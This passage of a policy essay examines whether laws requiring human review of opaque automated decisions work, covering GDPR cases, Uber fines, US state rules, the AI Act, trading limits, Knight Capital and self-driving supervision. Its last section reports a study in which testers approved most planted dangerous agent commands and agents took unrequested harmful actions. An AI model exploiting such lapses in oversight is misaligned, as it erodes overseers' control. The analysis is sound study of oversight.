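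Opacity gives a company little protection under this judgment. The right to an explanation applies even if the processing is highly complex. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A company that has no way to produce a meaningful explanation is in the same position as Htin's operators, who breach a statute merely by running the system.

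The explanation goes to the applicant, not the loan officer, but it can help the officer indirectly. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch regulator sees the explanation as a way for people to check the data and use their rights to human intervention and challenge. An applicant who learns that the bank recorded her income as €3,200 instead of €32,000 will spot the missing digit at once and can tell the officer, who has never met her and might have missed it.

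### No reviewer, or a reviewer who changes nothing

Two disputes about drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber show the difference between inadequate review and no review. In the first, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 on claims by drivers for Uber and a rival, Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that employees in a specialist team had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding. In Ola's case, the court applied Article 22 to automatic deductions from drivers' earnings and to scores estimating how likely a driver was to be committing fraud.

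The court reached this result by looking at the reviewers and what they did, so it did not need to know how the fraud software worked. Since Uber had the records and the staff, its failure to describe a real review counted against it.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints by 171 French drivers and concerned conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about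 the automated decisions.

This fine was for having no human review, so the decision does not show how much review would have been enough. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated on the case, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said in a statement quoted by PPC Land that a human should have looked at the decisions first, which at least indicates that review should come before deactivation.

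Uber has stopped the conduct and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company told the Associated Press that the regulator had examined policies Uber discontinued years ago, and that Uber's current safeguards include human reviews and a chance for drivers to appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

The Dutch authority addressed inadequate review separately in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft it put out for consultation before publishing its guidance that July. According to PPC Land, the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when a case warrants. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the final guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors,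 not only the algorithm's inputs. This matters a great deal for opaque systems because the other factors may include information the model lacked. Without them, a reviewer has to repeat the model's task from the same inputs and without its computing power.

The prohibition may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, to let organisations automate decisions fully even where a human could make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's member states appeared to drop the change in an early compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their overall position on the package on 21 October 2026, and Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament should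 settle its own in February. The two sides then have to negotiate.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

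The Act also reversed the default, so an organisation may now fully automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. If a bank refuses an ordinary loan after a sham review, the decision may therefore be unlawful in the EU. In Britain it can be lawful, but the bank owes the applicant safeguards, including a real reviewer if she asks for one.

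Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, predates the Act but covers the same question. Under the guidance, reviewers should not routinely apply a system's recommendation. They should weigh and interpret it, consider all the available input data and other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. None of this requires them to reconstruct the model's reasoning, although "interpret" comes close to requiring it.

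Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights put more weight on the reviewer's independence in a September 2026 report, whose recommendations are not law. The committee warned that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). It argued that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available.

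The committee's standard is demanding because it concerns the reviewer's thinking. A loan officer who reads "score: 412, refuse" before opening the file may sincerely believe that the payment history alone justified the refusal. The officer and the bank may both be unable to tell how much the score influenced the decision.

### California and Colorado want evidence

Two American states have tried to make the reviewer's contribution easier to check. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes the law's main duties, which start on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with supporting information, such as personnel records, work samples, a manager's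 evaluation or witness interviews. Employers must disregard any output that the reviewer finds no support for, or considers wrong, partial or misleading.

This last rule helps workers when a reviewer cannot tell whether an opaque system's output is right. A loan officer who has such doubts about a refusal will probably sign it, because the software has already drafted the letter and overruling it takes effort. Under SB 947, by contrast, an output fails if the reviewer cannot find support for it. The worker also receives a written notice afterwards and can ask for a description of the data the system used.

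Corroboration adds little, however, if it comes from the same source as the original record. Amazon told American labour regulators in 2018 that its productivity system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, though the company said supervisors could override them. The system counted the minutes a worker's scanner was idle. If a reviewer checked a dismissal against a log from the same scanner, a fault in the scanner would cause the same error in both records. An interview with a colleague who saw the worker clearing a blocked aisle would be independent evidence.

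SmarterArticles also cites Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which people rubber-stamp automated decisions, which takes those decisions outside rules written for full automation. SB 947 covers some of these arrangements because it applies to primary as well as sole reliance on automation. But an employer can still dispute that its reliance was primary. Workers cannot sue to settle the question, because only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

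Colorado addresses this problem with a presumption in the rules under its law on automated decisions, SB26-189. The state's Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central provisions. If an organisation reviews a system's ranking, score, classification or recommendation about a person before or during a decision, the rules presume that this output materially influenced the decision.

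An organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the system's output. That person must also have had expertise in the subject, the authority to conduct their own review and the time reasonably necessary to do it. Evidence that the organisation has made a decision inconsistent with the system's output also counts.

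In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on the ranked list.

A court can apply this test without knowing why the model ranked one candidate above another, because the test relies on ordinary evidence, namely interview notes, calendars and job descriptions. The test therefore suits opaque systems well, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. A record of disagreement shows that a reviewer had the power to depart from the output and used it, but not that the reviewer disagreed in the right cases. An employer could produce such a record by overruling a few outputs at random.

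The presumption determines whether the law covers a decision, not whether the decision was wrong or discriminatory. An organisation that cannot rebut it must tell the rejected person within 30 days what part the system played. If the person asks for a human review, the organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without AI assistance. By then an employer may have filled the job, so the review will often come too late to count as real-time supervision.

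Colorado's rules were not yet final in early December 2026. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to fix a breach. A court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### A secret score with warnings attached

American law has also accepted a much lighter safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the six-year sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. When imposing the sentence, the judge had referred to high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The maker treated the tool's method of weighing factors as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it had produced the scores.

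Loomis argued that this denied him due process, but the court disagreed. It reasoned that he could check much of the information behind the scores, since it came from public records and his own answers. The sentencing judge had also explained that the scores only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without them.

The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for a sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders and not a particular individual, that studies suggest such tools may wrongly rate minority offenders as higher risk, and that no validation study has been done for Wisconsin's population.

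A judge can learn from such warnings how the tool tends to go wrong, but not whether it went wrong about Loomis. If the scores overstate risk for some group, a judge could lower every estimate for that group a little, but could not identify the people whose original estimates were correct. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

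On paper, the Wisconsin judge had nearly everything that counts under Colorado's rules: authority, legal expertise, time and a file full of other evidence. The Wisconsin court accepted the judge's own statement that the scores had mattered little. Under a presumption like Colorado's, that statement would have needed support from evidence of an independent review, which a sentencing hearing with stated reasons might well have provided.

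### Which parts of a review does opacity defeat?

These laws and rulings broadly agree on what a reviewer needs, namely authority, time, competence, information and independence. Opacity affects each of them differently.

A person's authority to overrule a model depends on the organisation. A bank can let its officers grant loans to applicants who score below the cut-off even if nobody understands the model, and a regulator can verify this from the bank's written rules and its records of past cases. But if the bank lets officers overrule a score only by showing why it is wrong, they can never use that authority when the model is opaque. They can still use it if they need only give their own reasons for lending.

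The time a review needs depends on the task. No amount of time would let an officer trace a refusal through a large neural network, so a duty to do that would have no sensible time limit. Colorado's rules require time to analyse the other evidence, which might take twenty minutes for payslips and a bank statement. An organisation can provide that time, but it loses much of the speed that made automation attractive. Staney raises the same problem for recruiters, who bought ranking tools to get through candidates faster.

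A competent officer needs to understand lending, be able to read a set of accounts, and know how the model tends to fail. Opacity affects only the last of these, because nobody can list every weakness of a model that nobody fully understands. Testing and experience can still reveal some weaknesses. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly calls for people who oversee high-risk systems to know those systems' limitations.

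Opacity most affects the information available to the reviewer, but it hides only the model's grounds for this particular refusal, not the applicant's documents or the bank's lending policy. The Dutch guidance and the rules in California and Colorado all direct the reviewer to information outside the output, and their main duties do not require access to the model's grounds for a review to be valid. The right to an explanation belongs chiefly to the person affected.

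Independent review allows these laws to work despite opacity. An officer who forms a view from the file before seeing the score can compare the two, even if the score comes from a black box. If the officer sees the score first, they may unknowingly look for reasons to support it. A bank can hide the score until the officer has recorded a provisional decision. None of the laws described here clearly requires this, but it would give the bank better evidence of an independent review than the officer's word.

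These laws require the reviewer to decide the case again instead of auditing how the machine decided it. They therefore avoid the second premise of the argument from opacity, that recognising a bad decision requires access to the reasons for it. This gives the duty a definite legal meaning, but its practical value depends on how good the reviewer's decision is.

### The loan refusal

Suppose the bank's software drafts 120 refusals a day and one officer signs them all. In an eight-hour day, the officer has four minutes for each. Over a month of 20 working days, the officer sees 2,400 refusals and changes 3. The officer has formal authority to grant a loan and can see the application and the score, but never asks for further documents.

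Under the GDPR, a regulator could reasonably conclude that these refusals rest solely on automated processing. The officer spends four minutes on each file and has no outside information, which suggests that the officer adds little to the score. The low number of changes would not be enough by itself, since the model might be excellent. If the regulator reached that conclusion, the bank would need to rely on one of the exceptions, probably by arguing that automation is necessary for the contract, and provide a proper review on request. If the bank bought the score from an agency and followed it almost every time, the agency would also be making an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

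The officer's signature helps the bank even less under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles, consumers may request human intervention, an explanation and a review of the decision whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. The assessment need not be fully automated, so an applicant keeps these rights even if the officer genuinely reviewed the decision.

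Now suppose the bank reforms the process. The officer receives fewer files, reads each one before seeing the score and can telephone the applicant. In one file, the officer finds three missed payments from two years ago, then sees that the model has scored the applicant low. The applicant explains that she was in hospital at the time and sends a discharge letter. The officer can now see that the missed payments are a poor guide to her reliability and can grant the loan. The officer still does not know how much the missed payments lowered the score, if at all, but the review works because it brought in a fact the model did not have.

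In other files the officer learns nothing new but would still have approved the loan. Suppose there are 100 such disagreements with the model and, unknown to the officer, 70 of the applicants would default and 30 would repay. If the officer always defers to the model, the 30 who would repay are refused loans. If the officer always overrules it, all 100 get loans, including the 70 who would default. To do better, the officer has to tell the two groups apart, and neither the file nor the score provides a way to do that. Giving the officer the final word by law does not make their judgement in these cases better than the model's.

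Correcting errors may not be the only reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues, whose work Crick cites, point out that people in automated systems can also justify a decision, take responsibility for it or slow it down. An applicant may value a hearing from someone who can answer her, even if she is still refused. But a bank that offers the hearing as a safeguard against wrong refusals is promising to correct them, and it may have no way to do that for an applicant who has an accurate file and no new facts to offer.

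## What do laws that require supervision of a running system require?

The kind of review that keeps a loan refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR takes minutes, which is too long for faster systems. Some laws therefore require people to watch a system as it runs and step in when something looks wrong. The broadest is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as the bank's loan model. Financial regulators had already imposed similar duties on automated trading, and Germany has one for driverless vehicles.

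### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* mainly regulates design. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a loan model might program it to hold borderline cases and instruct banks to have an officer decide them.

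The article then requires the provider to enable overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. This requires knowledge about the system in general. For example, a bank might learn from test results that its model is unreliable for self-employed applicants, whose income varies, even if nobody can explain why it refused a particular applicant.

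Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Awareness of the bias is easier to provide than resistance to it. A provider could arguably comply by putting a warning on the screen, but an officer who has read the warning may rely on the score as much as before.

Opacity most threatens the next clause, which requires that overseers be able to correctly interpret the output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. Interpreting a score of 412 might mean knowing that about one in five applicants with that score would default, or it might mean knowing why this applicant scored 412. The bank can work out the default rate from past loans, but there may be no way for anyone to determine the reasons for one score. The reference to available tools suggests that the law does not require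 more than current methods can provide.

Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They can therefore intervene in any decision but don't have to examine each one. A loan officer who could overturn any refusal but reviewed only one in fifty might well satisfy this clause.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This is simple for a loan model, because applications can wait in a queue. A coding agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database is harder to stop safely, because an abrupt halt might leave the records split between the old database and the new one. Its provider has to work out beforehand what a safe state would be.

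A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires supervision of each decision, and the reviewers can check a match themselves by comparing the two photographs, whatever features the software relied on.

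If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). The second reviewer catches fewer errors if the same lookalikes fool both. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, fields where such systems are particularly attractive.

### What the deployer must do

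The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires a deployer of a high-risk system, such as a bank, to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

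If the bank has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay. It must immediately report any serious incident it identifies.

A regulator could find breaches of most of these duties without knowing why the model refused anyone. It could ask who the overseer is, what training that person had, whether the logs from five months ago still exist, and how many days passed between the first warning sign and the suspension. But the duty to suspend, like an employer's liability for negligent supervision, starts only when there is a warning sign.

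A financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law automatically fulfils the AI Act's monitoring duty. Banking law therefore mostly determines how a bank must monitor a loan model, although the bank must still appoint competent overseers.

### Does "as appropriate and proportionate" answer the argument from opacity?

The provider must enable all these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". A defender of Article 14 could use this phrase to answer the argument from opacity. On this reading, if nobody can explain the model's individual decisions, enabling the loan officer to explain them is not appropriate, so the law does not require it.

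The phrase is hardly needed for most of the list, because a person can learn a system's limits, override an output or press a stop button without knowing the grounds for any decision. Only the clause on interpreting output might require knowing them, and there the phrase protects providers from a duty they could not meet.

The protection that keeps this duty from being impossible also makes it less definite, and so closer to being empty in law. A provider may consider a list of the four most influential factors proportionate, while a regulator may want a tool that lets the officer change the inputs and see how the score changes. Article 14 does not settle the disagreement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds similar difficulties throughout Article 14, where it remains hard to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise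 their own automation bias, and when they understand a system's limits well enough.

The phrase qualifies the list of abilities but not the opening requirement that people can effectively oversee the system. Suppose a provider sells a system for a use in which no person could recognise or prevent its dangerous errors. The provider could argue that it had enabled everything proportionate, and a regulator could reply that the system still fails the opening requirement. If the regulator were right, Article 14 would effectively ban that use, much like the impossible statutory duties that Htin describes. No court has decided the point, because Article 14 does not yet apply.

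The wording of a law also cannot make supervision more effective, because an officer who cannot recognise a wrongful refusal will miss it whether or not the law excuses the failure.

### When Article 14 will apply, and who will fill in the details

High-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and biometric identification. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

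The same regulation softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Private banks have no such deadline. If a bank keeps using a loan model that went on sale in 2027, and the provider does not significantly change its design, Article 14 might not apply to that model for years.

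Much of the detail will come from standards. The European standards bodies are drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. Once the EU lists a finished standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Until then, providers must decide for themselves what effective oversight means.

The European Commission took the view in draft guidelines of May 2026 that involving a person does not remove a system's high-risk status. If the final version keeps this view, a bank could not avoid Article 14 on the ground that an officer signs each refusal. The officer's involvement could still take the refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but only if the officer actually reviews the decision.

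### Five seconds to raise an alarm

Article 14 sets no time limit for noticing that something has gone wrong, but European trading law does. Investment firms use algorithms that place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time, during the hours when it sends orders, for signs of disorderly trading. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not answer to that trader must do this monitoring. Their systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.

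The five-second limit applies to the alert. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", and may have to withdraw from the market in an orderly way. According to a parallel European Union regulation for trading venues, the limit is five seconds because alerts should come as close to instantly as technology allows if they are to be effective.

An algorithm can do a lot of damage in five seconds, so the regulation also requires automatic limits that act before the human monitors do. Price collars block orders outside a set price range. Other limits cap the value and size of an order and the number of messages the firm can send to the market. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on. The firm also needs a "kill functionality" to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. For this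 to work, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from.

The regulation also requires compliance staff to have at least "a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know them in detail. Under the preamble, a firm's regular self-assessment should give it "a full understanding" of its systems, including any it bought from others. A firm that uses a large neural network to trade would struggle to claim a full understanding of it.

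However, the binding rules on testing mostly concern behaviour. The firm's test methods must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. Once a year, the firm must run its systems at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. It can do all of this even if nobody can explain the algorithm's individual orders.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

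American law relies on similar limits. The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also catch orders that are clearly erroneous in price or size, or look like duplicates. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted the rule in 2010 and first enforced it against Knight Capital, a large stockbroker.

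According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new code in late July 2012 on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was meant to stop sending orders once a customer's request was complete, but a change in 2005 had disabled this check, and nobody had retested the function.

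When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server. The server sent millions of orders to fill them and kept sending more after they were filled. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. At an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second, even an alert sent at the European five-second limit would have come after about 7,000 trades.

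A working position limit would have stopped the orders sooner. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight's positions would have passed in about a second at the morning's average pace. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool raised no alerts, so it relied entirely on people watching it, and it did not display the limits, so they had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from.

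Knight had also received a warning. In the 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

This software was ordinary code, not opaque in the way a neural network is, and a programmer with enough time could have traced the fault line by line. Knight's technicians tried to find it while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The staff would have done better to stop the system before looking for an explanation.

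Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings and, according to the SEC, paid a $12 million penalty. Some of the breaches involved mismarking short sales and failing to locate shares to borrow for them. The breaches of the market access rule were control failures, including missing limits, no link between limits and orders, an incomplete written description of the safeguards, and inadequate reviews of whether they worked. The rule therefore imposes a specific legal duty to supervise. It is also useful in practice, since a limit that cut off orders at $2 million would have prevented nearly all of the loss without anyone needing to know what was wrong.

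### Germany's technical supervisor

Driverless vehicles have to make decisions about as quickly as a human driver, so a person in a control room cannot approve each turn of the wheel. Since 28 July 2021, German law has allowed vehicles without a driver in designated areas, provided a natural person can intervene in an emergency, as the law firm Luther explains in *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*. The law calls this role technical supervision, and it does not include driving. Rödl's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, which discusses the draft law, describes a person who can only approve or specify manoeuvres or deactivate the system, while the vehicle plans and steers for itself.

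Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane and the vehicle could get past only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle must first enter what the law calls a minimal-risk state. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/29875* describes this as coming to a standstill in the safest place possible. The vehicle then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the situation. The supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor specifies a different manoeuvre, the vehicle must check it and stay where it is if the manoeuvre would put anyone at risk.

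The supervisor can meet this duty without knowing how the software arrived at its proposal, because they need only judge whether the road is clear, and camera images can show that. If the images are too poor to judge, the supervisor has no duty to release the vehicle, and it stays where it is. Waiting is usually safe because the vehicle has already stopped.

The difficulty arises before the vehicle requests help. These rules cover Level 4 automation. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explains that a Level 4 system is supposed to recognise all its limits and always be able to reach a safe state, so nobody has to watch it continuously. If a vehicle misreads a scene without detecting the error, it will not stop or send a proposal, and the supervisor may learn of the error only from an accident. Protection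 against such errors has to come from testing and approval before the vehicle goes on the road, and from regular inspections.

Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper by the German digital industry association, calls the compulsory full check every 90 days disproportionate and the compulsory test drive unnecessary, because the vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. Self-diagnosis may well find a worn brake sooner than an inspector would, but it is weak evidence about faults in the diagnostic system itself, and those faults would leave the technical supervisor without a warning. Bitkom also wants companies, not only individuals, to be able to act as technical supervisor.

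There is little practical experience by which to judge the German rules. The research service found in May 2026 that manufacturers had not yet introduced Level 4 vehicles in significant numbers, although many German cities were running trials on public transport.

### The crash in Tempe

The alternative is for a person to watch continuously for errors that the vehicle does not report. Uber relied on this when it tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, and her job was to take over when necessary.

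The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to avoid reacting to false alarms. It had also switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking while the car drove itself. Vasquez received an audible warning about 0.2 seconds before the crash.

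Vasquez had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television programme. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. They named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its safety drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible, although Uber had designed both the car's delay and the driver's job.

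The software's opacity hardly affected what Vasquez had to do. A driver watching the road could have seen a woman with a bicycle without knowing how the software classified her. The duty was specific, and a court could find a breach from video of the driver's face. In practice, it required the driver to pay attention during hours when the car needed no help, which people often fail to do.

For several seconds, the car's software had repeatedly changed its classification of something ahead, and the driver had no way of knowing. An alert triggered by these changes could have made Vasquez look up in time, even without explaining the cause. But it might also have sounded for every plastic bag and overhanging branch, and a driver who hears a false alarm every few minutes may stop responding. Uber's one-second delay was meant to address the same kind of problem, but it used up time the car needed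 for braking.

### Harm that stays within the limits

Supervisors in trading and driving can usually do their job without knowing a system's reasons because they can see the harm in the size of a position or on the road ahead. But a wrongful loan refusal may not be visible anywhere, because it looks exactly like a justified one. A bank that watches only its totals will probably miss it.

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a month and its model normally refuses 2,400 of them. Chance alone gives the monthly number of refusals a standard deviation of about 43 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.24 × 0.76). If the bank sets its alert at three standard deviations, the alert will go off only when refusals rise by about 130, so a fault in the model that causes ten wrongful refusals a month will almost never trigger it. If the bank lowers the threshold to ten extra refusals, the alert will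 go off in about two months out of five when nothing has changed.

Some faults would not change the refusal rate. A model might refuse 100 people who would have repaid and instead accept 100 who will not. The bank will eventually notice the extra defaults, but not that the people it refused would have repaid. A fault present from the first day is even harder to detect, because the bank's baseline already includes it.

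Finer measurements, such as refusal rates by district or type of employment, would help the bank detect faults that mainly affect one group. The bank could also lend to a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse and see how many repay, to learn how often the model is wrong about such people. But this would cost money, and the bank still wouldn't know whether the model was wrong about any applicant who was actually refused.

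Trading law addresses a similar gap. Someone can manipulate a market with orders that each stay within every price and size limit, so the Delegated Regulation requires separate automated surveillance that compares patterns of orders to detect manipulation. Its alerts are not due until the next trading day. Most of the trades concerned have already gone through by then, so this surveillance does not supervise them in real time.

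Limits can also apply to kinds of action instead of amounts. For example, a rule could hold every irreversible deletion for a day, which works because all such deletions are dangerous enough to justify a pause. The bank could hold every refusal in the same way, but someone would then have to separate the justified refusals from the rest, which would mean reviewing individual files again.

Whether a cap helps also depends on the kind of harm. Knight's financial losses added up, so a cap on the total would have limited the damage whatever its cause. A cap on total refusals would not help an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses well before reaching the cap. She bears all the harm of that decision, and the bank's accuracy with the other 9,999 applicants does not make up for it. Article 14 covers risks to both fundamental rights and safety, but monitoring and a stop button suit the safety risks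 much better. The applicant may have to detect the error herself. She knows her own income, and Article 26 will at least require the bank to tell her that it used a high-risk system.

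## How well do people catch bad decisions as they are made?

A bank needs someone to read individual files to find ten wrongful refusals among 2,400, and laws that require a reviewer depend on that person noticing what is wrong. Researchers can test whether reviewers do by planting a bad decision and counting how many of them stop it. In such tests, people miss many bad decisions that they could recognise without knowing the system's reasons.

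### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of this kind. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

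The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that now reviews actions by default for many users, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

The testers would have added little as a backup to the automated check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, about 15%. Using both the check and the testers would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

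Developers who could lose a week's work might look harder than the study's testers, who had no stake in the code. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it reports no false alarm rate for the testers or the check in this experiment. Without that rate, a high score is hard to interpret, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

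Developers working on their own projects do have a stake in the outcome. They reject 39% of plans, but they still approve 97% of permission prompts. Many of the commands they approve are probably harmless, but other figures suggest that users also tire of prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

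Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

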